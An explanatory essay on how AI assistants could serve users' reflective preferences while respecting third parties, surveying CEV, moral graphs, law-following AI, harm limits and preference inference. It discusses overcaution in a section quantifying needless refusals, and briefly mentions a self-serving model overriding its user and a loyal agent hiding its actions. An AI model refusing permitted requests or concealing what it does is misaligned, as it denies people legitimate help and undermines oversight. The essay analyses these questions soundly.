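Even honest modellers have to make judgements of their own. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a theory of preferences can't determine what counts as full information or which conditions distort a choice. A man may put his career before his family out of ambition or because the people around him pressure him to. His choices look the same either way, and the modeller has to decide whether such pressure is a distortion to remove or an ordinary part of social life.

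Yudkowsky is aware of the danger. He thinks people should extrapolate a friend's wishes only as far as the friend would readily agree. If the friend, Fred, has heard the argument and still disagrees, they should accept his decision. But Yudkowsky does not apply this rule to a very powerful machine. He thinks a genie that warned Fred about a deadly wish and then granted it would not be helping Fred.

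To limit the programmers' influence, he would allow them about three attempts at defining the procedure. Choosing among three options takes log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information, which he treats as their acceptable share of influence over the future. Programmers who ran sixteen versions and kept their favourite would in effect be choosing the outcome. He also considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would see the predicted outcome and could only approve it or shut the machine down.

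These limits make it harder to steer the result by trial and error. But the 1.6 bits measure only the choice among three definitions, and each definition involves a great many further choices. Yudkowsky accepts that the programmers' choices will make a huge difference whether they like it or not.

His rule for friends suits a present-day assistant much better than his rule for genies, because the assistant can tell its user that the diamond is in the other box and let her ask again. If she would accept the correction as soon as she heard it, a system that serves reflective preferences behaves almost exactly like one that informs its user and then defers to her. The two systems behave differently when she hears the explanation and still says no, which is also when a mistaken or self-serving model could do the most damage.

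### Would reflection make people kinder?

Reflection can remove some harmful desires. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred has decided to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If Fred outgrew his hatred, he would be horrified by the plan, so killing Steve is not part of his volition.

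This works because Fred already disapproves of his hatred. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that reason can tell people what is true and how to get what they want, but can't by itself give them their ultimate aims. The philosopher Allan Gibbard illustrates the point with a coherent Caligula, an imaginary version of the cruel Roman emperor who wants above all to make other people suffer. He has no false beliefs, his aims don't conflict, and he has no wish to be different. Learning more about his victims' pain makes him a more skilful torturer, and an adviser that shared his aims and knew every fact would help him plan.

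Very few people are like Caligula, but many would be only a little bothered by harm to a stranger. The user who wants the loud party could learn exactly how it would affect the tenant's night, feel mildly sorry, and go ahead.

Kantians reply that Caligula has made a mistake in his reasoning. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Christine Korsgaard argues, roughly, that when Caligula acts, he treats his own aims as reasons. He can do this only if he takes himself to matter as a being who can reflect and set aims. His victims are beings of the same kind. Korsgaard holds that reasons are essentially public, so his victims' humanity must give him reasons just as his own does. If she is right, full reflection would lead Caligula to give up his aim of harming them.

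Critics dispute the claim that reasons are public. Two chess players can each recognise that the other has good reason to win, without either having a reason to let the other win. Caligula could likewise admit that his victim has excellent reason to run away and still chase him, apparently without contradicting himself.

Even if Korsgaard is right, a machine might correctly predict that Caligula would never accept her argument, however long he thought about it. To remove his cruelty, the machine's designers would have to model a Caligula who was perfectly rational by Kantian standards. They would then be ruling out the cruelty on the basis of Kantian theory rather than anything Caligula was ever likely to think. Yudkowsky tried to avoid taking sides. In his view, if there is a moral argument every open-minded person must accept, extrapolated humanity will accept it, but he doubts there is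 one.

A designer could instead build empathy into the reflection. Rosati noted that an ideal adviser has to empathise with a tactless man's friends to understand how he hurts them. Such an adviser might well want him to be gentler. But if the man has no empathy, she thinks, he may have no more reason to listen than someone who hates chocolate has to order chocolate pie because an imaginary self who loves it wants him to. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals about who to be are part of his motivation, so the adviser's judgement can take account of them. This helps if the tactless man would like to be kind, but Caligula has no such ideal, so an adviser with compassion that he lacks would be giving him somebody else's preferences.

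Pooling everyone's wishes might protect people from one another even if reflection didn't improve them. Yudkowsky argues that hatreds cancel out, because hostile nations each want the other to lose, while goodwill adds up, because people who wish everyone well want the same thing. But this protects only those whose wishes are included. If 80% of people remained selfish after extrapolation, he admits, they might let anyone with enough computing power create innocent minds and torture them, since the 80% would lose nothing by it. He refused to prevent this with a built-in bill of rights, because he expected at least three of any ten rights he wrote to be wrong. Stopping such an outcome would be up to the Last Judge.

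### A map of wiser values

Researchers can ask people which changes of mind count as progress, even though no one can yet compute what humanity would want on reflection. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried this with 500 people representative of Americans in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three messages to a chatbot: one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose ten-year-old wouldn't do his homework, and one asking what weapons rioters had used on 6 January 2021.

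The language model GPT-4 then interviewed each participant about what a chatbot should consider in replying. If someone began with a slogan such as "abortion is murder", it asked about choices in their own life, or about people they admired and what those people paid attention to. It turned the answers into a *values card*, a short list of things to attend to when choosing. The card left out anything that was only a means to an end. For example, someone picking a restaurant for dinner with an old friend might check that it is open and good for an intimate talk, but only the intimacy would go on the card. The interviews produced a card for 97% of participants.

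Klingefjord and colleagues then tried to find out which values people considered wiser. They count one value as wiser than another in a given context if someone who had learned to choose by it would no longer need the other. The wiser value might clarify what had mattered about the old one, or balance it against other concerns. GPT-4 wrote stories in which a fictional person moved from one value to another, and participants said whether the person had become wiser. If a majority said yes, the two values were linked. The resulting *moral graph* had 85 values and 100 links.

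They used PageRank, the method behind Google's early search rankings, to choose the best value for each context. PageRank passes support along chains of links. Suppose ten people judge value A wiser than value B, and four judge value D wiser than A. A simple count of votes would rank A first, but PageRank ranks D first because it passes A's support on to D.

About 89% of participants felt that the process represented them well, and the same share thought their own value had ended up in a fair position on the graph. Klingefjord and colleagues also looked at participants who said they had had or considered an abortion. The value these people expressed most often, "Informed Autonomy", rose towards the top of the PageRank results as more judgements came in, while its rank by direct votes slipped slightly. This result is encouraging because nobody had specified whose experience was relevant, but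 it covers only one value in one scenario.

The moral graph records judgments made with far less than full information and unlimited reflection. The median participant spent fifteen minutes on it, and participants judged a fictional person's change of mind instead of going through one themselves. GPT-4 wrote every story to make the change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants may have been responding to good storytelling. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the result. Researchers could test this by writing a second story for each pair with the change reversed. If majorities approved of both directions, the links would be very weak evidence that one value is wiser than the other.

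The graph has one advantage over CEV, because people can inspect it and trace a winning value back to the participants who expressed it. But it doesn't resolve conflicts in which one side's gain is the other's loss. For example, the user and the tenant might agree that a good host is considerate and still both want the same four hours of the night. Klingefjord and colleagues expect such conflicts to appear as cycles in the graph, and suggest settling them by a vote or by giving people separate models.

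### Recording people's reasons

Values cards are an early example of what Edelman and colleagues call *thick models of value*. A ranking can record that a woman puts honesty above tact, but not that she does so because honesty makes trust possible. It also treats her scrolling at midnight as a preference like any other. A thick model would record her reasons and restrict what can count as a value, much as a grammar restricts what can count as a sentence without telling anyone what to say. An assistant asked about health might learn that the user wanted vitality and joy, not the longest possible life. The model should also help distinguish a change of mind the user would endorse from one caused by manipulation.

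Edelman and colleagues describe this approach as "still mostly theoretical" and say that few implementations exist. It records the reasons a person has now and tries to recognise improvements. This is less ambitious than the philosophical ideal, because it doesn't try to predict where her reflection would end.

Someone still has to write the grammar that defines what counts as a value. Edelman and colleagues want it to accept love, responsibility and community, and to exclude fads and addictions. Ambition, piety and a taste for luxury are harder to classify. Edelman and colleagues reply that every method of asking people what they value contains assumptions about what is worth caring about, and that designers should state these openly. A user can at least dispute a written definition, which she cannot do with a prediction of what she would want on reflection. But a definition that admits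 whatever a person sincerely cares about for its own sake will admit Caligula's cruelty. If its writers exclude cruelty, they have made the moral judgement that reflection was supposed to make unnecessary.

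## The view that norms and rights should limit what an AI does for its user

On this view, an AI system pursues its user's aims within limits that protect other people, even when breaking those limits would greatly benefit the user. The people Caligula would hurt, for example, can insist on a rule against cruelty even if his own reflection would not lead him to it.

People who will never agree about how to live can still agree about what they don't want done to them. A Jesuit and a professional gambler want very different things from life, but neither wants the other's assistant to read his email, forge his signature or empty his bank account. They can agree to rule these acts out without deciding how to weigh prayer against poker. Each gives up little, because he seldom wants to do these things himself, and in return he is safer from everyone else's assistant.

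Limits also avoid both of Russell's problems with Robbie. A Robbie that served only Harriet would steal for her, and one that weighed everyone's preferences equally would leave her dinner uncooked to help in a famine. A Robbie with limits would cook the dinner and wouldn't steal. It would also need much less information than an impartial robot, since it could obey a rule against opening other people's letters without knowing how much they would mind.

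### What a ranking leaves out

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue for this view at length. They reject four theses and say that most approaches to AI alignment assume at least two of them:

1. People choose more or less as if they were maximising a utility function.
2. Rational agents maximise expected utility, and engineers should design and analyse AI systems by that standard.
3. An AI system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences as fully as possible.
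4. An AI system that serves many people should satisfy their combined preferences as fully as possible.

Part of their case against the first thesis is that a preference is a *thin* concept, because it leaves out the person's reasons. Suppose an assistant sees two users turn down a steakhouse, a burger bar and a kebab shop. One is a vegetarian and the other has given up meat for Lent. They rank the restaurants identically, but only the second user will want to eat meat again after Easter.

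A utility function also assumes that people can always trade one value against another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who can't rank a democracy where she risks severe poverty against a country with material security but no political freedom. They suggest modelling such a decision in three steps. She *evaluates* the options by each of her values separately, then *commensurates* the values, which means trading them off as far as she can, and then decides. An assistant using this model could notice that she was stuck at the second step and help her understand the choice without claiming to know which country was better.

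Their objection to the second thesis matters most for third parties. Expected utility theory sets a standard for pursuing preferences consistently, but it has no test for whether those preferences are acceptable, so someone as cruel as Caligula could satisfy every axiom.

### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would replace the third thesis with standards that suit the system's role. They would hold a general-purpose assistant to the ideal of a good assistant, one that doesn't assume it knows what its user wants and that lets her values change without manipulating them. It might refuse to harm other people for her, and if she wants to hurt someone in anger, it might try to talk her out of it.

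They think developers already do something like this. Annotators in preference training usually judge which answer follows the instructions better or does less harm, not which they would enjoy more. Their marks are evidence about a standard, just as a driving examiner's marks are evidence about safe driving.

Confusing what users would enjoy with what a model should do can leave out the people a system affects. Suppose a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a model that could generate copyrighted stories, and most say yes. Their answers are good evidence of what they would enjoy, but poor evidence of what the model should do, because the developer hasn't asked the writers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto. For judgements about harm, a developer might choose annotators from the groups most exposed to it, who also tend to know more about its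 effects.

In place of the fourth thesis, they want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate its standards, so a chatbot and a self-driving car would have different ones. They consider this more realistic than a machine that maximises humanity's combined preferences. No developer who could realistically build such a machine has an incentive to do so, and whoever controlled it would have immense power. When negotiation would take too long, a system could follow norms that people would have agreed to. But somebody has to predict what people would have agreed to, and a developer who makes that prediction can shape the result, just as it can when predicting what a user would want on reflection.

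### Which effects count as harm

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compare their limits to the *harm principle*, which John Stuart Mill set out in *On Liberty* (1859). Mill held that society may force an adult to act against his will only to prevent harm to others, not for his own good. An assistant that followed this principle would help its user spend her savings on a restaurant that was bound to fail, but wouldn't help her put mice in a competitor's kitchen.

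Mill did not count every unwelcome effect as harm. He thought that someone offended by a neighbour's religion has no claim to stop it, and that a candidate who wins a post fairly does not wrong the losers, although they are worse off. On this account, the Prude has no say over what the Lewd reads. But an engineer who adopts this account can't measure harm just by asking people how much they mind something. She needs a list of interests that deserve protection, and people may agree that it should include life and property but disagree about sleep.

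Mill's principle limits the use of force, and an assistant that declines to help isn't forcing anyone. Its user can still hire the band herself. A developer could therefore reasonably have an assistant decline in some cases where Mill would not have let the police intervene, though declining becomes more like force if people come to depend on their assistants for nearly everything.

Korinek and Balwit's test needs less agreement, because their partial ranking contains only the comparisons that society broadly accepts. One way to apply it is to rule out every option that society agrees is worse than another available option, then choose the user's favourite from the rest. Suppose an agent planning a party is considering a quiet dinner, music until eleven, music until three, and music until three with the fire exit locked to keep out gatecrashers. Nearly everyone would rank the last plan below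 the same party with the exit open, so the agent rules it out. People disagree about how to rank the other three, so the agent can choose whichever its user prefers.

This procedure protects people least when their interests conflict most. Playing music until three is good for the user and bad for the tenant, so society may not have settled how it ranks against the quiet dinner. If it hasn't, the agent is free to do what its user wants, even though this leaves the tenant worse off.

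### Agents that obey the law

The laws of most societies already contain many agreed limits. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) define AI agents as systems that can do computer-based tasks as competently as human experts, and argue that developers should design them to obey human laws. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) traces their argument to the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. A human agent keeps her duty to obey the law, partly so that her employer can't use her to profit at other people's expense. O'Keefe and colleagues want AI agents to refuse illegal acts in the same way, even when those acts would serve the people they work for.

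Relying on liability alone gives a purely loyal agent a reason to hide what it does, because its user pays only for harm that someone traces to her. A law-following agent has no such reason, because it refuses to break the law even if nobody would ever find out.

O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, argue that before a government entrusts its powers to AI agents, someone must verify that the agents will obey the law even when told not to. Human officials sometimes refuse unlawful orders, and a government that replaced them with obedient software would remove that check.

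It is less clear which laws an agent should follow. The forum post *Law-Following AI 1* proposes a defined set rather than every law. A critic replies there that a system that follows human preferences will obey any law that is obviously good in all circumstances anyway. That may be true of a system that serves everyone, but one that serves Harriet has no such reason to obey a law that protects other people from her. The case for a limited set is stronger for minor offences, because few people would want an agent to refuse absolutely to let a delivery van double-park for two minutes outside a hospital.

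Existing law can also require too little. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions that are harmless when people take them may be harmful when AI systems take them at superhuman speed or scale. It also discusses the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's idea that people can accept the law as a standard for their own conduct instead of merely trying to avoid penalties. An agent with that attitude would treat the purpose of a noise ordinance as a reason not to exploit a gap in it by playing heavy bass. More than forty scholars discussed law-following AI at a workshop in August 2025, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises their ideas without claiming a consensus.

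### A price or a limit

An engineer can build concern for other people into an agent's target in two main ways. Let *B(a)* be the benefit of action *a* to the user and *Hᵢ(a)* the harm to person *i*. The first way is to subtract each person's harm at a price *pᵢ*:

$$\max_a \; B(a) - \sum_i p_i H_i(a)$$

The second is to maximise the user's benefit subject to a limit *Lᵢ* on the harm to each person:

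$$\max_a \; B(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad H_i(a) \le L_i \text{ for every } i$$

Suppose a party lasting *h* hours is worth 500*h* − 62.5*h*² dollars to the user. The best length for the user is four hours, which is worth $1,000. The tenant loses an hour of sleep for each hour of music. The agent could count each lost hour as $300, the average per hour that the tenant would ask to put up with four hours, or it could limit the tenant's loss to one hour.

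| How much the user values the party | Length with a $300 price | Length with a one-hour limit | Price that would match the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.6 hours | 1 hour | $375 |
| Twice as much | 2.8 hours | 1 hour | $750 |
| Ten times as much | 3.76 hours | 1 hour | $3,750 |

With a fixed price, the tenant loses more sleep as the user becomes keener on the party or richer, whereas with a limit the tenant's loss stays the same. Some price always gives the same result as the limit, as the last column shows, but that price rises with the user's enthusiasm. Economists call it the *shadow price* of the limit, and it equals the benefit the user would gain if the limit were slightly looser.

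A limit on the harm done to each person does little to prevent small harms to many people. If the limit is five minutes of delay per person, an agent is allowed to delay a million strangers by a minute each to save its user an hour. An agent that puts a price on delay would add up the lost minutes and refuse, unless the price was tiny. A designer who prefers limits can add a second limit on total harm.

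### Whose influence rises and whose falls

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, work out what such limits do when one AI system serves many people. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an outcome's features. Everyone's welfare is then a linear function of the same list of numbers, which they call the model's *impact*, so a computer can find the highest total welfare subject to limits on how much each person can lose.

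Two of the three kinds of limit they study shift influence in opposite directions. A *welfare floor* prevents any person's welfare from falling below a set level. An *externality bound* restricts how much everyone else can lose in total when the system accommodates one person.

Suppose a system decides what share of a street's deliveries should arrive at night. Having all of them arrive at night, rather than none, is worth +10 to a baker, +2 to a café owner and −3 to each of two neighbours. The total is +6, so without a limit the system schedules them all at night.

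With a floor of −1 for each person, only a third can arrive at night. Counting the neighbours' welfare double has the same effect. Their weighted losses of 12 then cancel the others' gains of 12, so going past a third no longer raises the total.

A bound could replace the floor, so that the three people other than the baker can lose at most 1 in total. Together they would lose 4 if all the deliveries came at night, so only a quarter of the deliveries can come then. This is equivalent to counting each of them two and a half times as much as the baker.

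| Limit | Share at night | Baker's weight | Café owner's weight | Each neighbour's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Welfare floor | One-third | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Externality bound | One-quarter | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The floor raises the influence of people who would otherwise lose too much, while the bound reduces the influence, relative to everyone else, of a person whose wishes would cause the others to lose too much. Only the floor protects individuals. If the café owner gained 6 instead of 2, her gain would offset the neighbours' losses and the bound would have no effect, but each neighbour would still lose 3.

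Wojtowicz and colleagues tested floors, or minimum levels of welfare for each person, using data from 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers. Ordinary preference training and maximising total welfare both left some people worse off than if the model had picked answers at random. Floors kept everyone at or above the chosen minimum, but people did worse on average as the floors rose. A small number of people whose preferences were hard to accommodate accounted for most of this loss.

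"Harm" in that experiment means getting answers one likes less, which is very different from what Mill meant by harm. If the Prude hates what other people read, a floor on his satisfaction would give him extra influence over what they read. A floor works like a right only if it covers interests that people are entitled to have protected.

### What developers have written

AI companies already combine the weighing of harms with fixed limits in the documents that describe how their models should behave. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 distinguishes *principals*, whose instructions Claude should act on, from everyone else. If Claude negotiates for a user, it should be honest and considerate towards the other party but not represent that party's interests. For most possible harms, under the constitution, Claude should weigh factors such as how likely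 and severe the harm is, whether it is reversible and how many people it would affect. A short list of *hard constraints*, including a ban on helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties, is exempt from this weighing. These constraints restrict Claude's own actions and do not give it a goal of preventing such acts by others, so it can always comply by refusing.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec put the company's own rules above instructions from developers and users. Those rules tell the model not to act illegally or hand over private information about people. The Model Spec also tells the model not to take it upon itself to enforce law or morality, for example by acting as a vigilante.

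Neither document gives the tenant a right to quiet, so an assistant would rely mostly on its own judgement in handling the party. The documents are also not the kind of agreement that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want. Both companies have consulted outsiders, but they wrote the rules themselves and can change them.

### Protecting people's options

Heitzig and Potham (2025) make a different proposal in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. They want AI agents to increase human power, by which they mean people's ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals. Their agent forms no beliefs about what anyone currently wants, because they think preferences change and nobody can reliably infer them from behaviour.

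For each goal *g* that a person might have, the agent estimates the chance *V(g)* that she could achieve it, given what she knows, how well she reasons and what others are likely to do. Her power, in bits, is

$$W = \log_2 \sum_g V(g)^2$$

A person who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power, and one who can choose among eight has 3 bits. The measure squares the chance of reaching each goal, so reliable control counts for more. If she can choose only between two coin tosses, each of which leads to one of two outcomes, she can reach any of four goals with a chance of one-half, so her power is log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

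The agent combines people's power at a given time by adding up −2^(−*W*) across everyone, where *W* is a person's power in bits. A gain therefore adds more to the total when it goes to someone with little power. Suppose two people each have 1 bit. Their total is −½ − ½ = −1. If one loses her last choice and falls to 0 bits, she alone contributes −1, so no increase in the other person's power can bring the total back to −1. Heitzig and Potham relate this to minimal individual rights.

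The protection fails if enough other people gain. Taking someone's last choice lowers the total by ½, and raising another person from 1 bit to 2 increases it by ¼, so the total goes up if three people gain that much. A designer who wanted to rule out this trade would have to add a minimum level for each person.

A measure that counts goals also depends on which goals are on the list. A shopper who can choose among sixteen salad dressings has 4 bits of power from that choice alone, and losing the chance to see her daughter could reduce her measured power by much less. People also often want to give up options, for instance by marrying or by locking savings away until retirement, and an agent that maximised their power would have some reason to discourage them. Heitzig and Potham claim only that suitable measures of power might be safer targets than utility.

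### Who makes the agreement

People who can do well without an agreement have more bargaining power. Suppose two groups would have 100 units between them if they agreed on a rule. If neither would get anything without it, an even division gives each 50. If one group would get 40 without a rule and the other nothing, splitting the remaining 60 evenly gives the first group 70 and the second 30. Both groups are better off with the rule, so both agree to it, but it preserves the first group's initial advantage.

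Zhi-Xuan and colleagues anticipate this. They want bargaining to start from a fair position, or developers to follow rules they can justify to each person on grounds nobody could reasonably reject. If people can't agree on more, they hope people will at least agree on minimal safety standards. But a company can't create a fair starting position by changing how it trains a model, and the people least able to bargain for a fair position may most need limits on what an AI does for its user.

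The law has the same weakness. In 1850 the United States Congress passed a law requiring citizens to help capture people who had escaped slavery, when called upon. An agent that obeyed every law would have helped. Requiring the agent to obey only a chosen set of laws would avoid this, but whoever chose the set would need a moral standard other than the law.

Agreements also become outdated. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model people whose values adapt to changing circumstances while their AI assistants pull them back towards values they held in the past. If circumstances change at a steady speed *v*, their equations imply that people's values eventually lag behind by

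$$\text{gap} = \frac{v}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

Here *w* is how quickly people learn from their circumstances, *α* is the strength of the assistant's pull, and *λ* is how quickly the assistant updates its picture of them. With *α* at 0.2 and *λ* at 0.05, the gap is five times what it would be without assistants. For a code that nobody could revise, *λ* would be zero and the gap would keep growing. The model assumes that each set of circumstances has a best set of values, so it illustrates the danger but doesn't measure its size.

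### When harm is only possible

Almost anything an assistant does carries some risk to others. If it orders a taxi, there is a tiny chance that the taxi will hit a pedestrian. A limit that allowed no chance of injury would rule out ordering taxis, so designers need a threshold for acceptable risk.

Suppose an agent may do anything that has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring someone. The rule permits an act with a 1 in 20,000 chance. If the agent does 10,000 such acts, the chance of at least one injury is

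$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{20{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 39\%$$

although it never broke the rule. If the threshold applies to the whole series instead, the agent has to stop after two acts, even though the third is no more dangerous than the first. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised this kind of difficulty for absolute moral rules in 2006.

One remedy is to limit the expected harm an agent may cause each person over a period such as a year. The agent could order many taxis across a city but couldn't repeatedly expose the same pedestrian to danger. A small chance of serious injury would count toward the same limit as a certainty of lost sleep, which some defenders of rights will dislike. But the limit still wouldn't rise because the user stood to benefit.

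Anthropic's constitution suggests a related method for requests that might be malicious, which is to imagine the same message sent by a thousand different people and choose the best policy for all of them. A model should refuse some requests even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. It can grant others even if most senders have bad intentions, because the answer could do little harm.

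### Needless refusals

A strict limit on helping with harm can stop many more innocent people than guilty ones. Suppose a million people ask an assistant to find out where someone lives, and one in a thousand is a stalker. A filter that stops 95% of the stalkers and 2% of everyone else would turn away 950 stalkers and 19,980 other people, such as old friends and lawyers serving papers. About 95% of the refusals would be needless.

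That is roughly 21 innocent people turned away for each stalker. Many people would accept that ratio to prevent stalking, but hardly anyone would to prevent unwanted pizza deliveries. An assistant that always refused to help with either would treat the two cases alike.

Designers can at least find out how much total welfare is lost by making a floor stricter. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the highest achievable total welfare never rises as a floor goes up, and that each further increase loses at least as much welfare as an equal one before it. A developer could keep raising the floor until the next increase no longer seemed worth the lost welfare. That would mean weighing the harm against the benefit to the user, which may be a reasonable way to set limits on noise or delay. Defenders of rights would not accept it for forgery or poisoning, because they think the user's benefit should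 carry no weight in those cases.

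## Do choices, ratings and payments show what people want?

To weigh the tenant's sleep against the user's party, a developer has to know how much each of them cares. Nobody can observe wants directly, so a system has to infer them from what people do, including what they click, buy and say when asked.

Suppose an office worker passes a snack table every afternoon and takes a doughnut instead of an apple on 73 days out of 100. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the doughnut a log-odds score about 1 higher than the apple's. If that score measures what he wants, an assistant that shops for him should buy doughnuts. But he would make the same choices if he wanted the apple every day and gave in to the smell of sugar on 73 of them. In that case, the assistant should keep doughnuts out of the house. Watching him for another year wouldn't show which explanation is right, because both predict that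 he takes doughnuts at the same rate.

In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed how general this problem is. They described a person by a reward function *R*, which represents what she wants, and a planner *p*, which turns those wants into behaviour. Many different pairs of *R* and *p* produce exactly the same behaviour. For example, she may be perfectly rational and do what she most wants, be perfectly anti-rational and do what she least wants, or want nothing and act from habit.

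Armstrong and Mindermann proved that choosing the simplest explanation of people's behaviour isn't enough to infer what they want, because these absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. An accurate account of a person, biases included, is probably more complicated. An observer therefore has to make some assumption about how people go wrong, which behaviour alone can't supply.

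Preference training usually assumes that people's errors are random and become rarer as more is at stake. A craving doesn't fit this assumption, because it pushes the office worker the same way every afternoon. Other evidence can help identify a craving. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research showing that people often plan to wait for a better reward while both options are far off, then switch to the immediate one as it gets close. If the worker orders apples on Monday for the whole week but takes doughnuts when the time comes, a craving becomes a more plausible explanation for the doughnuts. However, he may have ordered the apples to impress the colleague who collects the orders.

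Ambiguity about what a user wants can also affect third parties. A user who throws a loud party every month may want loud music, or may want company and think loud music will attract people. If the user wants company, an agent could suggest a long dinner instead, which would let a neighboring tenant sleep.

### When choosing and paying disagree

Kanwal and Tran note that people's expressed preferences can change depending on whether they choose, rate or price the options. The best-known case dates from the early 1970s, when the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets. One bet in each pair gave a good chance of a modest prize, and the other a small chance of a large one. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one.

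An agent that trusted the prices could lose money for its user. Suppose the user would sell the safe bet for $8 and the risky one for $12, but would choose the safe one if offered both. Going by the prices, the agent trades his safe bet and $3 for the risky one. The user then swaps the risky bet back for the safe one, which leaves him $3 poorer.

Payments also depend on what other people are doing. In experiments that Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues reported in 2023, American students who used TikTok asked for an average of about $59 to leave it for four weeks while everyone else stayed. But they would have paid an average of about $28 for the other students on their campus to leave along with them. An agent that relied only on the first figure would value TikTok at about $59 per student, although many of the students would have preferred that nobody had it.

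### Staying longer and enjoying it less

Most social media companies earn their money from advertising (ProMarket, *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media*, 2025), so their ranking systems favour whatever keeps people on the site. This can do harm because people don't always stay longest with what they value most.

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan questioned that assumption in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). In their model a user has a reflective side, which cares about how well she spends her time, and an impulsive side, which reaches for the next item whether or not it is worth watching. A simplified version shows what can go wrong. The reflective side decides whether to open a video app, and the impulsive side decides how long she stays. Each video is worth *v* to her and takes time worth *c*, and after each one there is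 a chance *p* that impulse carries her on to another. Her average satisfaction from a session is

$$S = \frac{v - c}{1 - p}$$

where 1/(1 − *p*) is the average number of videos she watches. In the table, her time is worth 3 per video.

| Feed | Value of each video | Chance of watching another | Videos per session | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentaries | 5 | 50% | 2 | 4 |
| Celebrity clips | 3.2 | 90% | 10 | 2 |
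| Celebrity clips with ads | 2.9 | 90% | 10 | −1 |

A company that tested the first two feeds would see viewing rise fivefold with the celebrity clips and might count this as a success, although her satisfaction had halved. If the company instead found better documentaries and she watched more of them, viewing and satisfaction would rise together. Satisfaction falls as viewing rises when the net value of each video falls by a larger factor than the number of videos she watches grows.

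The third feed is bad enough that her reflective side would delete the app. So a company that maximises viewing has a reason to make the feed nearly worthless to her, but not so bad that she deletes the app. If she does, the company's data will show a heavy user leaving with little warning that she was unhappy.

Users can try to change what a system shows them by not clicking on things they would like to see less of. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out how much foresight this takes. In one example, someone opens a music service at work and wants calm music. She is also a fan of a singer whose songs would keep her listening longer but distract her. The service earns more when she listens longer, and other users like the singer too, so it plays the singer by default.

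Let *b* be the calm music and *a* the singer, with rewards to her of *r(b)* and *r(a)*. If she can't steer the service without refusing the singer outright, she does so only if her planning horizon, counted in recommendations, is longer than

$$\frac{r(b)}{r(b) - r(a)}$$

Suppose calm music is worth 10 to her and the singer 8. She loses 8 by refusing the singer once, and each calm piece afterwards is worth only 2 more than the song it replaces, so she has to look five recommendations ahead to break even. If the singer is worth 9, she has to look ten ahead. If she looks less far ahead than she needs to, she keeps clicking on the singer, and the service infers that she prefers the singer.

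Shirali finds that a button for showing disinterest can help, even if pressing it takes her a little effort. If the singer holds her attention twice as long as calm music does, and the effort of pressing the button is set at 1, the threshold falls from 5 to 3.5. The button helps less the more tempting the singer is, and it wouldn't help at all if the singer held her attention ten times as long as calm music does.

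This result is theoretical and assumes that she knows what each kind of music is worth to her and that the service can tell what strategy she is following. But Shirali cites experiments in which people do adjust their behaviour to influence recommendations. Some clicks are therefore intended as signals to the system, like the woman's deliberate choice of one paperclip and one staple, and a system that assumes they simply show what the person prefers will misinterpret them.

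### What Twitter users said about their feeds

The natural remedy is to ask people what they want. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared what Twitter's ranking algorithm chose with what users said they wanted. The researchers ran the experiment in February 2023 with about 800 users, so the results describe an older version of the site. For each user, they collected about ten tweets from the top of the algorithm's timeline and about ten from a timeline that showed the newest tweets first. The user then answered questions about each tweet, including how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

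Of the political tweets the algorithm selected, 62% expressed anger and 46% attacked the other political side, compared with 52% and 38% in the newest-first timeline. Users reported that the algorithm's tweets made them feel worse about their political opponents. Across all topics, users liked the algorithm's selections slightly better than the newest tweets, but they didn't prefer its political selections, so a designer who looked only at overall satisfaction would have missed the problem with political tweets.

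Milli and colleagues also built a third timeline that ranked the same tweets by users' answers. It contained less anger and hostility, mainly because it removed attacks on the reader's own side, according to the 2023 version of the paper. It left most attacks on the other side in place. The feed people asked for was therefore more pleasant to read, but it might confirm what they already believed. Someone who thinks a good feed should challenge its readers will object to this, though their objection is to what people want rather than to how the experiment measured it.

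Later experiments changed the feed itself. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), researchers showed some users fewer posts hostile to the other party and other users more. While reading, people who saw fewer such posts reported about 5 points less anger and 4 points less sadness, and people who saw more reported increases of about the same size. These effects were gone by the end of the experiment. Neither change to the feed measurably affected how many times a day people used the site.

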